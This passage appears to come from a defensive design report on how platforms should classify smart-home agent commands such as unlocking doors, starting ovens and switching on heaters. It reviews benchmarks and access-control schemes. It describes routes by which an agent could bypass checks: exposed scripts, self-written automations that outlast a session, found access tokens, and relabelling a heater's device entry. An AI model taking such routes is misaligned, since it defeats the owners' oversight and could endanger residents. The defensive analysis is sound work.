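A safer design keeps the PIN away from the agent. The agent proposes the command, the platform shows a prompt on the owner's phone, and the phone sends the PIN to the lock maker's server without passing it through the language model. The phone should ask for the PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan each time, in a window the agent cannot operate.

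The prompt should also name the command. In Google's example, the assistant asks only for the security code, without repeating that it is about to unlock the door. One of the models that Masood and colleagues tested issued an unlock command when told to secure the front door. A person who had made that request might well supply the code, assuming that locking needed it. A PIN keeps out strangers, but adding the question "Unlock the front door?" would probably catch such a mistake more reliably than the PIN alone.

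Digital keys avoid the spoken number. Google's release notes describe locks that accept a key stored in Google Wallet, the company's phone app for cards and passes. Alexander (2026) announced keyless entry in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*. If people open the door with their phones when they arrive, they have less reason to ask an agent to do it.

A PIN also protects a lock only from commands that pass through whatever checks the PIN. In the program that riddix describes, the bridge between Home Assistant and the Matter platforms does the checking. An agent that connects directly to Home Assistant bypasses the bridge, so it could unlock the door without entering the PIN. To prevent this, the owner would have to deny the agent access to the lock or have the lock itself check the PIN.

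Some households may still want the agent to unlock the door unattended, for instance to let in a cleaner while everyone is at work. They should not give it a family member's PIN. Google Home lets an owner create a guest passcode that works only at set times and revoke it later. If the lock accepts such a code for remote commands, the agent could have one that works only on Tuesdays from ten to twelve, which would limit unattended unlocking to two hours a week.

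## Presence of occupants

The cleaner's guest code also works when a seven-year-old is home sick and a parent has gone to the pharmacy. The agent would then let someone in while the child is alone.

Having someone at home can make a command safer or more dangerous. An awake adult can smell a coat scorching on a heater and unplug the heater. But a closing garage door can strike people, a siren can wake them, and a lock that needs a key on the inside can trap them.

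US rules reduce the danger from garage doors without requiring anyone to check who is there. DASMA's *Safety Guidelines For Garage Door Systems* (2020), from the door industry's trade association, warn that a badly adjusted door can kill someone as it closes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires openers to be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds. If someone closes the door from elsewhere, the opener must first sound an alarm and flash a light for at least five seconds, according to the copy of the rule on LegalFix. The rule calls this "unattended operation" even when a person has pressed the button. The warning does not depend on a sensor detecting anyone, but a toddler may not understand it. DASMA also says that some third-party devices and apps lack certification, so an owner should check for it before letting an agent close the door through one.

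### Awake, asleep, alone or out

The main dangers of the household's commands change with who is there:

| Command | Awake adult at home | Everyone asleep | Child alone | Empty home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at 200 °C for 30 minutes | Can smell burning and switch the oven off | May not wake until the smoke alarm sounds | May touch the hot oven | Nobody gets burnt, but a fire can spread |
| Switch on the heater's plug | Can take a coat off the heater | A fire may trap them upstairs | May play close to the heater | A fire can spread |
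| Open the main water valve | Notices a leak fairly soon | A leak runs until morning | May not know how to stop a leak | A leak runs until someone returns |
| Unlock the front door | May see who comes in | An intruder can reach the bedrooms | May wander out, or meet a stranger | A burglar can steal but meets nobody |
| Lock the front door | Can turn the bolt by hand | Can turn the bolt after waking | May not manage the bolt | May shut out someone in the garden |
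| Arm the burglar alarm in empty-home mode | Sets off the siren by walking around | Set off the siren on the way to the bathroom | May panic at the siren | The alarm works as intended |
| Silence the smoke alarm | Can check the kitchen first | May die in a fire | May not know to leave | Neighbours lose a warning |

Commands that turn on heat-producing devices are most dangerous when everyone is asleep, because people can get hurt and nobody is awake to step in. A platform that records only "home" or "away" records the same status for a sleeping family as for an adult who is awake.

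*Context-aware Authorization in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2011) suggested that permission to use dangerous household equipment could depend on whether an adult is near the child. When an agent operates the equipment, it needs to check who is at home as well as who made the request, because the requester may be elsewhere. For example, a parent at the office might ask the agent to start dinner while a child is home alone with the hot oven.

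### The same smoke alarm with and without a cook

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models find out what is happening in a home before they act. Each model controlled a simulated robot and the home's connected devices. In four of the 20 tasks, a smoke alarm goes off, and the cause is an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The agent should switch off the stove if a pan is overheating or burning, but it fails the task if it does so when the resident is cooking.

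GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best overall score, switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm in both the fire task and the cooking task, before looking through a camera. It identified the cook about 15 seconds later. It had time to look first, because in the simulation a house camera takes half a second to capture an image and the overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm.

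Checking an image first did not always lead to the right decision. Claude Sonnet 5 always took an image before shutting off the stove or the water, but it still shut one off in five of the eight runs where the alarm was harmless or faulty. Gemma 4 31B made this mistake in only one of the eight, but it often failed to call for help in real emergencies.

ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring counts an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency as equal failures. For a household, a spoilt meal matters far less than a fire, so switching the stove off first is defensible if the agent has no quick way to see the kitchen.

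None of the six models locked the home after the resident left. When given only labels for objects and people's postures, without images, Astra called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed.

### PromptShield Home

Even when someone is in the room, the agent has to work out whether that person is giving it a command. *PromptShield Home* tests this with 19 scenarios. Three researchers scripted each scenario before filming, specifying the device command and the right decision (execute, block or ask the user). Two researchers then acted out the scenes. At least five authors reviewed every clip and its label, and the team kept only the clips on which all reviewers agreed. The labels are therefore consistent, but nobody outside the team checked them.

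Some scenarios come in pairs, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or someone talking to themselves and someone giving a command. Another pair shows an empty room and an occupied one, but these are still images with no command to decide on, and the published scores leave them out. The results therefore don't show whether the models can recognise an empty room.

The 17 scored scenarios are video clips. The agent should act in three, including the real fall, and not in the other 14. The team tested a vision model (Qwen3-VL-30B) and a smaller model that also processes sound (Omni-7B), with different amounts of added text. The team also tried three defences that combine several model calls.

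| Set-up | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Audio-visual model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Audio-visual model with a speech transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
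| Defence: vote among three samples | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defence: separate checks of addressee, safety and authorisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence: a judge model compares two models' decisions | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the results, the vision model with a transcript acted wrongly four times and the judge model completed one of the three required actions, although the researchers write that every language model acted wrongly at most once and completed none. The row for traditional detectors records what the researchers expected wake-word, pose and text detectors to do, not measured results.

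The separate checks had the highest accuracy, 82%, by blocking everything. The audio-visual model usually asked a question, but this was not a reliable sign of caution because its decision changed across five runs in 16 of the 17 scenarios.

None of the set-ups with a language model called for help after the real fall. The researchers suggest using a physical sensor to detect falls and a language model to filter out false alarms. The models they tested would be poor filters, because most of the set-ups blocked the alert for the real fall. A safer design would have the agent ask the person on the floor whether they are all right, and call for help if they do not answer.

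### Which people and circumstances users consider important

In the survey by He and colleagues described earlier, each participant considered one of 22 functions, so only about 19 people judged each function. Participants said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should always, sometimes or never have access to the function, and which of eight circumstances should affect access.

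Age mattered most often, to 78.1% of participants on average. Recent use of the device mattered to 51.7%, other people nearby to 43.6%, and the device's current state to 23.7%. Among the participants who cared about people nearby, some would allow more when they were at home themselves because they could supervise, while others would allow less because people could simply ask them.

Owners may disagree about how many questions an agent should ask while they are at home. One parent may want fewer because they can see what the agent is doing, and another may want more because they are there to answer. A platform could offer both settings for lights and music. With an oven, having an awake adult there reduces the danger whichever setting the owner prefers.

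He et al. derived default policies from the survey answers. Under these policies, anyone at home may adjust the lights, but young children may use nothing without supervision. Visitors may use devices only while they are in the house, and may not control locks, doors or cameras. An agent that takes spoken requests from anyone in the room would need similar limits, and would first have to recognise who is speaking. The survey did not cover ovens, heaters, valves or alarms, so it gives no direct evidence about most of the dangerous commands in a household.

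In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the system to ask before it closed a drawer or moved. They also wanted to know where it would go. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full, so a rule that always required confirmation would not suit them.

### How platforms infer presence

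Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer (2018) point out in *Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things* that a system can track whether "the user is at home" only by using several devices. Google Home combines phones with other devices. A phone counts as home when it enters a virtual boundary around the house or joins the home Wi-Fi. Thermostats, speakers and televisions can add evidence that someone is there, such as movement, a voice command or a change of volume.

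A phone's location is an unreliable sign of who is home. A small child may not have a phone, and a parent may leave one behind. Google's *Learn about presence sensing & how to manage your data* describes a household where only one person has enrolled a phone. When that person leaves, the system treats the home as empty and turns off the lights while others are still there. Someone can also borrow a phone, which matters most where detecting a device relaxes a security check, as with the key fob that replaces Google's door challenge.

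In *SoK* (2021), He, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 94 pairings of a sensor with a fact it could detect, such as whether a room is empty. They judged, from product descriptions and research papers rather than laboratory tests, that someone could defeat 64 of the pairings by blocking or jamming the sensor.

Motion sensors respond to changes in infrared radiation, so they can miss someone lying still, and a moving cat can look like an occupant. Cameras can distinguish a cat from a person, but they record far more than whether someone is there, and many people would not want one in a bedroom. A piece of paper over the lens also makes an occupied room look empty.

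Sensors have even more trouble detecting whether an awake adult is present. One radar system in the review missed about one in ten sleeping people. Systems that estimate age from a face were off by roughly two and a half to six years, and a six-year error could classify a 12-year-old as an adult. Recording each family member's age during set-up is more reliable but does not help with visitors.

### How often "occupied" is wrong

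Suppose the household's home is empty 30% of the time. A sensor reports "occupied" in 95% of the hours when somebody is home and, because of the cat, in 10% of the hours when nobody is. Over 1,000 hours, it gives these reports:

| | "Occupied" | "Empty" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is home | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Nobody is home | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

About 4.3% of the sensor's "occupied" reports (30 of 695) are wrong, compared with about 11.5% of its "empty" reports (35 of 305). If the agent armed the burglar alarm in empty-home mode whenever the sensor reported "empty", it would do so with someone home about one time in nine.

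These shares depend on how often the home is empty as well as on the sensor. If the home were empty 60% of the time, 13.6% of the same sensor's "occupied" reports would come from an empty home.

Sleep is a bigger problem for heat commands. If everyone sleeps at home for the same eight hours a night, they are asleep for about 333 of the 1,000 hours, and the sensor reports "occupied" in about 317 of those. Adding the 30 hours when it reports "occupied" but the home is empty gives 347, so about half of all "occupied" reports come when nobody is awake at home to notice a fire. A rule that lets the agent start the oven only when the sensor reports "occupied" therefore provides much less supervision than the 4.3% suggests.

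A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two such sensors made independent errors and the platform required both to report "occupied", only about 0.5% of those joint reports would come from an empty home. But the platform would also wrongly withhold permission in about 10% of occupied hours. Two motion sensors would do worse because the same cat can trigger both, so a motion sensor and a phone are a better pair.

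### When occupants disagree

*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) points out that smart homes affect everyone who lives in them, but makers often do not design them well for multiple users. *PromptShield Home* has one scenario with conflicting occupants and accepts either asking or blocking. That is sensible when two parents want different things and the agent has no good reason to prefer one of them.

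When occupants disagree and one option is safer, the agent should choose that option. If one person wants the oven on and another wants it off, it should stay off until they agree. Anyone in the house, including a child or a babysitter, should be able to have the agent switch it off. When both options can cause harm, for example if one person is too hot and a frail grandparent is too cold, the agent should keep the temperature within a safe range and let them decide.

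The platform also has to decide whose approval counts. A parent at the office may own the account, but a closing garage door could hit the babysitter at home. For commands that could injure someone in the house, the platform should ask a person who is there for approval, or at least let that person cancel.

Requiring the account owner's approval does not protect other occupants from the owner. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, found that in many households men managed the devices and permissions while women were "passenger" users. An abusive partner with that control could approve commands that use the locks, cameras or heating against the other person. The analysis by He, Zhao and colleagues excludes this threat because access rules alone are not enough to defend against it.

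A scheme can still limit the damage by keeping manual controls working and barring the agent from deleting records. In the survey by He and colleagues, an average of 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access to any given function, but only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete the lock's activity log.

### When presence is unknown

A platform may be unable to determine who is home because a battery is flat or two sensors disagree. Home Assistant's *Device tracker* has "unknown" and "unavailable" states for this, in addition to home and away. In Google Home, the house is always set to Home or Away, so a rule that uses only this setting cannot distinguish an empty home from missing data. Google's *Learn about presence-based automations* tells users not to rely on automations for safety or security.

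A rule's wording determines what happens when presence data is missing. "Start the oven unless everyone is away" starts it when presence is unknown, while "start the oven only if someone is home" does not. He, Zhao and colleagues recommend that every access rule have a secure default, so that missing data does not help an attacker.

Neither "home" nor "away" is the secure default for every command. The scheme should assume whichever is worse for the command in question:

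| Command | What to assume | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Start the oven | Nobody awake is home | Wait until someone at home approves |
| Open the main water valve | Nobody is home to notice a leak | Wait until someone at home approves |
| Arm the burglar alarm | Someone is home | Use the night mode |
| Lock a door that needs a key on the inside | Someone is home | Leave it unlocked and notify the family |
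| Close a garage door | Someone is near the door | Ask first, and close it only with the opener's warning |
| Lower the heating | Someone frail is home | Stay above the safe minimum |
| Switch the oven off | Either | Switch it off |

The agent can also ask the family whether anyone is home. If nobody replies, the house may be empty or everyone may be asleep, so the agent should continue to treat presence as unknown. A "yes" becomes outdated, just as pressing the oven's remote-start button shows only that someone was there at the time.

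## Combining the criteria into allowed, confirm-first and barred

A command can rate low on one criterion and high on another, as unlocking the front door does, but a platform has to put it in a single class. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining the four ratings.

### Three combination rules

The simplest rule is to assign each command a tier based on its worst rating. FIPS 199, a US federal standard for classifying information systems, uses the same approach. According to Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, an organisation rates a system low, moderate or high on each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three becomes the rating of the whole system.

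Another rule adds the ratings and compares the total with two cut-offs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the text commands that coding agents send to a computer's operating system. Its software weights four kinds of evidence about a command and adds them up. A command with a low total runs, one with a high total does not, and one in between gets a closer look.

The third rule uses vetoes, which are conditions that determine the outcome regardless of the total. Liu and colleagues also use vetoes. For example, their software blocks a command in the middle band without further examination if it would write to a protected location.

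The table below applies all three rules to the invented household. The scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements, and run from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe). *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for add-on skills that agents can install. The presence score assumes that the platform does not know who is home, so it reflects the worst plausible case. The main valve does not supply fire sprinklers.

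- **Worst rating:** 0 or 1 means allowed, 2 means confirm-first, and 3 means barred.
- **Total:** 0 to 3 means allowed, 4 to 7 means confirm-first, and 8 or more means barred. Unlike the cut-offs from Tyche's clustering, these stay the same when the household buys another device.
- **Total with vetoes:** the total decides, except that the agent may never silence a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm or start heat that has no end time.

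| Command | Hazard | Hard to undo | Security | Presence | Total | Worst rating | Total alone | Total with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the oven off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lock the front door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Close the main water valve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sound the siren when no sensor has been triggered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Allowed | Confirm-first | Confirm-first |
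| Cook at 200 °C for 30 minutes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Confirm-first | Confirm-first | Confirm-first |
| Open the main water valve | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Barred | Confirm-first | Confirm-first |
| Silence the smoke alarm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Barred | Confirm-first | Barred |
| Unlock the front door | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Barred | Confirm-first | Confirm-first |
| Disarm the burglar alarm | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Barred | Confirm-first | Confirm-first |
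| Preheat the oven with no end time | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Barred | Confirm-first | Barred |
| Switch on the plug with the heater | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Six of the eleven commands change class depending on how the ratings are combined. If the worst rating decides, the agent can never unlock the door, even when a parent can see the courier on the doorbell camera. Treating a 3 as confirm-first would let the parent approve the unlock, but it would also let a parent at the office approve silencing the smoke alarm. The worst-rating rule works better in FIPS 199, where a high rating calls for stronger protection but doesn't bar anyone from using the system.

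Adding the ratings leads to a more dangerous mistake. Silencing the smoke alarm scores 6, the same as cooking dinner and less than unlocking the door, because it directly heats nothing and lets nobody in. Any cut-off low enough to bar it would also bar cooking, opening the valve, unlocking and disarming. Counting presence three times would raise silencing to 12 and unlocking to 11, but changing a single score could easily erase that one-point gap. Liu and colleagues could tune their weights on a set of commands with known labels, but there seems to be no comparable set for household devices. Addition can also count the same danger repeatedly, as with the heater, whose three 3s all come from one possible fire.

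Vetoes correct the worst errors and are easy to explain to a family. They also handle facts that scores capture badly. If the main valve supplied fire sprinklers, closing it might still score low, but one more veto would bar it. A designer who forgets a veto must rely on the total score for that case. The last column agrees with the classes suggested earlier for each device, but this isn't independent evidence for the rule because those classes guided the choice of vetoes.

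### Windley's rules for Home Assistant

In *Childproofing the Control Plane*, Windley builds a scheme almost entirely from vetoes and permissions, with no scores. The rules are in Cedar, a language for writing permissions that a program can check. When an agent named OpenClaw proposes an action in Home Assistant, its software checks the rules before making the call.

The rule against unlocking doors has four parts:

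- `forbid` makes the rule a ban.
- `principal == Agent::"openclaw"` limits the ban to this agent, so a parent can still unlock the door in the Home Assistant app.
- `action == Action::"lock.unlock"` limits it to unlocking. Locking is a separate action.
- `resource in Entity::"security_devices"` applies it to every device in a group with that name. If the owner installs a second lock and forgets to add it to the group, the ban does not cover it.

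According to Cedar's documentation, a single matching ban overrides any number of matching permissions. For example, a ban on unlocking the front door still holds if the owner later writes a rule that lets the agent control everything in the hall. AWS, the company behind Cedar, used automated reasoning to prove that the program that checks the rules works this way and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof covers only how the program combines rules, so the owner could still write the wrong ones.

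Windley's examples contain a mistake of this kind. The ban on opening the garage uses `==` with the name of a group, while the lock rule uses `in`. In Cedar, `==` matches only the exact item named, so the ban would not match a request to open an individual garage door. The door would probably stay shut anyway, because Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and Windley permits only lights and climate control.

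A broad permission can override the limits in a narrower one. One of Windley's rules lets the agent set temperatures on all comfort devices. Another lets it set the bedroom air conditioner only when someone is home, between 18:00 and 23:59. If an owner used both and the air conditioner belonged to the comfort group, the time limit would have no effect, because the broader rule would already permit the command at 03:00. To enforce the limit, the owner would have to write it as a ban outside those hours.

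The examples also have no confirm-first class, since Cedar either allows or denies a request. A designer could add one by having the platform record whether a person has approved the particular command, and writing a rule that permits the command only if approval is recorded. Windley had not connected OpenClaw, Cedar and Home Assistant when publishing the rules, so they are an untested design. However, AWS uses the same logic commercially in its platform for running agents, according to its *Understanding Cedar policies*.

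### Conditions declared by the manufacturer

Windley relies on the owner to know which devices are dangerous. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Wi gives part of that job to the manufacturer, who knows how hot a heater gets and how long it can safely run. The manufacturer would publish these facts in "Fixed Label", a read-only field that Matter devices can already have. Wi's sample entries include "No-unattended", "Max-6h-cont" and "High-heat-gen". The user adds a separate label for the purpose of the action, such as warming the room before a child's bedtime.

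Wi gives an example in which a user says "Turn on the heater" and the system refuses. The system explains that the heater can reach high temperatures, that the manufacturer restricts remote operation, and that it cannot confirm the user is there. It then suggests checking the room first. Giving reasons helps the family tell a refusal from a fault and makes them less likely to look for a way around it.

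"No-unattended" here means that somebody should be near the heater, so a platform would have to check presence as well as approval.

Wi also assigns responsibility for accidents. If the manufacturer knew that a heater needed supervision and did not publish that information, the manufacturer is responsible. If the agent acted without the user's approval, or resolved a conflict between the two labels by itself, the agent's developer is responsible. This is a proposal, not a description of the law, but it would give manufacturers a reason to fill in the field.

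The proposal works poorly for the invented household's heater, which cannot publish anything because it has no network connection. The plug can, but its maker does not know that it powers a heater. Wi also wants to let manufacturers word their entries freely. A language model might be able to interpret "High-heat-gen", but a fixed program needs agreed terms. If only the model can read a label, the limit depends on how the model interprets it.

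It is also unclear whether a declared limit makes a command confirm-first or barred. In one of Wi's examples, a pet feeder is limited to two uses a day. The user has already used it twice by hand when the evening feed is due, so the agent asks whether to go ahead. *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions*, which sets out the checks in more detail, treats the manufacturer's boundaries as non-negotiable. A third feed and an unsupervised heater probably belong in different tiers, so manufacturers would need to mark which limits a user may override.

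### Gradients and time-limited permissions

Zhou's ranking of actions by risk runs from ordinary queries through lighting and air conditioning, camera analysis and door locks to high-risk alerts. The agent may carry out low-risk actions automatically, but a designer still has to decide where confirm-first begins and whether to bar anything. The list omits ovens, heaters and valves. Ranking alerts highest is also awkward, because asking a sleeping family to confirm a fire alert would delay a warning that should go out at once.

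Zhou's example of stronger authorisation is the "lease", a time-limited permission described in *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026). *HearthNet* divides the work in a smart home between one agent that plans and others that prepare device commands, which have no standing permission to change anything. For each change, the planning agent issues a lease that specifies the agent that may act, the device, the operation, the permitted range of settings, an expiry time and the version of the home's records on which the decision was based. A small program in front of each device rejects a command if the lease is missing, has expired, does not cover the command or refers to outdated records.

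A short-lived lease would suit a confirm-first command. Suppose a parent approves cooking a lasagne at 200 °C for 30 minutes, and the platform issues a lease that expires in five minutes. The agent cannot use that approval to heat the oven to 230 °C or to start it again tomorrow. If another agent has changed the oven's settings in the meantime, its recorded version no longer matches the lease, and the agent has to ask again. But if a person puts a plastic tray in the oven, the records don't change, so the lease remains valid.

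In live tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five commands with expired or invalid leases, and it rejected no valid commands. The test home had lights, speakers, a camera and a television, but no locks or heaters. More importantly, the agent that issues the leases is a language model. It is supposed to follow a written policy, but if it wrongly approves a command, the lease will still be valid and the device will carry out the command. Zhan and colleagues did not test compromised agents. For dangerous commands, a fixed program should issue the lease, and only after a person approves the command.

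### A fixed table or a rating made on the spot

A fixed table always gives the same result for the same inputs, and the owner can read it in advance, but it cannot account for facts its designer did not include. A language model can consider that it is two in the morning and that the doorbell camera does not recognise the caller, but it may misjudge those facts.

*Secure Task Delegation for Tool-Using Language Model Agents in Workflow Automation* (Chu, 2024), a student project at the University of Stuttgart, compares a task's risk with the risk the system will accept from the requester. A language model rates the task from 0 to 1 on physical, privacy and financial risk, and the system uses the highest rating. The risk it accepts depends on who is asking and how firmly it has identified them. An owner who only speaks to the system can start only low-risk tasks. Medium-risk tasks need a device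 login, and high-risk tasks typically need a fingerprint or face scan on a phone.

The scheme's roles are owner, adult, child and guest, and none of them fits an agent that switches on a heater at six in the morning because it expects the family to want it. A designer who borrows the scheme should add a role for the agent itself, with fewer permissions than the person it works for. Otherwise, commands the agent issues on its own initiative will have the owner's permissions.

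Chu tested four ways of rating risk on the same 54 cases. They included payments and messages as well as device commands.

| Method | Correct decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 36 | 66.7% |
| Fixed rules alone | 40 | 74.1% |
| Fixed rules, which the model may make stricter but not looser | 45 | 83.3% |
| Model informed by the rules, which may change the rating either way | 49 | 90.7% |

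The best method got four more cases right than the one that lets the model only raise ratings, meaning make them stricter. That margin is not a good enough reason to choose it for household devices. As in *HomeLoop*, the score counts both kinds of error equally, although an unnecessary question takes a few seconds and an unsafe permission may start a fire that destroys a kitchen. Chu also wrote the expected answers for the system under test, and 54 cases is a small sample. A model that can lower ratings can also wrongly lower the rating for starting the oven. It makes sense to let the model lower ratings for lamps and music, but only raise them for other devices.

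Liu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from adding a model. Their fixed rules alone reached an F1 score of 84.99%, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Consulting a model on borderline cases raised the score to 85.64%. But the danger of a computer command is often visible in its text, such as the name of the file it deletes. Household commands often lack such clues, so fixed rules will probably miss more dangerous commands in a home.

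Strict fixed rules can reduce how much work an agent completes. *POLAR* uses a hand-written table of how far each action can be undone and blocks actions that score below a threshold. In simulated customer-service work, this improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work. With one of the stronger models, the score for retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed work, so they don't show how much harm the table prevented.

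*POLAR* also takes a sensible approach to building the table: a model may draft an entry, but the entry takes effect only after a person accepts it. When the household buys a robot mower, the agent could draft ratings for the mower's commands, and the owner could check them before the agent uses it. This spares the owner the tedious drafting and gives them a chance to correct the model's mistakes before the ratings take effect.

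### Commands that nobody has rated

Until the owner has checked those ratings, the default rule decides what the agent may do with the mower. A software update can also add an unrated command to an oven that the family has owned for years.

The published schemes have different defaults. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Wi blocks an action unless all nine questions about it have answers, including what the action does physically and how long it may run. *Mesa-core*, a software library released in 2026 that checks agents' commands to Home Assistant, is less strict. Before the owner configures anything, it allows commands to lights, bars commands to locks and alarm panels, and treats everything else as confirm-first.

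OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats unknown risk as a separate category. The model must include a risk rating with each tool call that changes something. By default, OpenHands asks the user to confirm calls whose risk is high or unknown and runs low- and medium-risk calls without confirmation. A user can lower the confirmation threshold to medium or low but cannot set it to "unknown", because unknown is not a level on the scale from low to high.

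Household schemes can easily misclassify commands with missing ratings. If the software stores a missing rating as 0, a command with four missing ratings has a total of 0 and a worst rating of 0, so a command to a new gas fire would fall in the same class as switching the oven off. The software has to store "not rated" as a non-numeric value and apply the default rule before it does any arithmetic.

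OpenHands' default also misses calls that the model has rated wrongly, though it catches calls that the model has not rated. This gap matters more in a home. If an agent labels a heater command "low", the user will not be asked to confirm it.

Confirm-first is a reasonable default for most unrated household commands. Barring them all is safer, but an owner who has to write a rule for every new lamp may soon write one that allows every command in the house. The person asked to confirm may have no more information about the device than the table contains, so the agent should tell them that nobody has rated the command. The agent should not be able to issue unrated commands to devices that burn gas, produce heat or protect against fire. Reading a device's state can usually be allowed from the start, except for cameras and other devices whose data are private.

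### Scenes, schedules and automations

All of this assumes that the platform checks the command that reaches the device. An agent can issue a barred command indirectly by starting a scene, which sets several devices at once, or a script, which runs a list of commands. It may also be able to do so by creating a schedule, which issues commands later, or an automation, which issues them when something happens.

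A script can let an agent operate a device that the owner has hidden from it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that owners choose which devices to expose so that nobody operates locks and garage doors by accident. But according to *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, also from Home Assistant, an exposed script becomes a tool that the model can call directly. Suppose the owner hides the front door lock from the agent but exposes a script named "Good morning", which raises the blinds, starts the coffee machine and unlocks the door. The agent can then unlock the door by running the script. It may have no information that the script does this, because it chooses the script by a description that somebody wrote, and the description may mention only the coffee.

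The platform can close this gap by giving a script or scene the strictest class among its commands. *POLAR* similarly gives a sequence of actions the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. "Good morning" would be confirm-first because of the unlock command, and the prompt should name that command instead of reading "Run Good morning?". The platform also has to update the class when someone edits the script.

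Even the strictest class assigned to any one command can be too lenient for a combination. If the agent restarts the router and then unlocks the door, an intruder may enter while the cameras are offline. Each command has its own approval, but the parent who approved the restart did not know that an unlock would follow. Hossain and colleagues' scale separately rates how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others. A household could more simply block unlocking or disarming while the cameras are offline.

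If a platform checks only direct commands, an agent barred from switching on the heater can still write an automation that does so at six every morning. The command then comes from the platform's own scheduler and looks like something the owner set up. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected an agent to Home Assistant, and it wrote working automations. According to Glama, a directory of MCP servers, a community-made server also lets agents create and edit automations, scripts and scenes. Hossain and colleagues found that a misled agent can create scheduled jobs that outlast its session.

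The platform should check an automation's commands when the agent creates it and again each time it runs. The first check keeps out barred commands. The second is necessary because approving an oven to start every evening gives blanket permission, and a user who approved it in March has not checked that the oven is empty in June. A lease that expires after five minutes enforces the second check without extra rules, because it cannot cover a command issued the following week.

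An allowed command can also set off an automation that the owner wrote long ago. Suppose the front door unlocks whenever the hall lamp comes on between three and four in the afternoon, because a child gets home from school then and somebody used to switch the lamp on as a signal. If the agent switches on the lamp during that hour because the hall is dark, the door unlocks. The agent did not name the lock or run a script, and the automation worked as written.

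Turning on a lamp can trigger an automation that unlocks a door, so the platform has to record what started each chain of commands. If the agent started it, the agent's classes apply to every command that follows, so the lamp comes on but the unlock command waits for approval. If a parent presses the light switch, the automation runs as before. On platforms that don't keep this record, owners should look for automations that unlock, heat or disarm something, and make sure nothing the agent may operate can trigger them.

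### Enforcing the class outside the agent

A separate program must enforce each command's class, because the class has to hold even when the model is wrong. If the table is only in the agent's instructions, the same model that might confuse "secure the door" with "unlock the door" would also have to detect its own mistake.

That program has to cover every route to the device. In Windley's design, the agent's own software checks the Cedar rules before calling a tool. This check works as long as the agent has no other way to reach Home Assistant. If the agent can run programs on the same computer and finds an access token there, it can send the unlock command directly. *Mesa-core* has a related limitation. It returns "allowed", "ask first" or "no" but never communicates with Home Assistant, so the MCP server that uses it has to act on the answer.

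One such server, *Advanced Token Management (ATM)*, gives an agent a token with limited permissions. The *Mesa-core* library's developer reports that in a test, ATM blocked every attempted action on off-limits devices, while servers without the library blocked 10–16%. The difference is unsurprising because the test measures compliance with *Mesa-core*'s own rules, but the result shows that the other servers let most of these actions through.

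The firmest way to bar a command is to give the agent credentials that don't permit it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary token that the owner could revoke at any time, and left out the tools that control the underlying system. When they told the agent to access the restricted parts, it tried with the tools it had and failed. They also prudently connected no critical devices, because the token otherwise gave the agent a privileged user's access.

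The program also has to match each approval to the right command. One optional setting in *POLAR* searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and lets the action proceed if it finds one. In a home, this check could accept a "yes" to dimming the lights as approval to unlock the door.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the information used to classify its commands. In the invented household, switching on the plug is barred because the platform's records list it as powering a heater. If the agent can change that entry to "lamp", perhaps while tidying the device list, it can then switch on the heater without breaking any rule. Changes to device types, groups, ratings and exposure settings therefore need to be barred too, and the owner has to make them without the agent.

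## Where platforms and proposals disagree

If the invented household ran its devices through Google Home, an outside agent such as Claude could not unlock the front door. With Home Assistant's default settings, the same agent could unlock it once someone approved the tool call. The platforms guard against different dangers, which also affects what an agent may do with the oven, the heater and the water valve.

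### Google Home and outside agents

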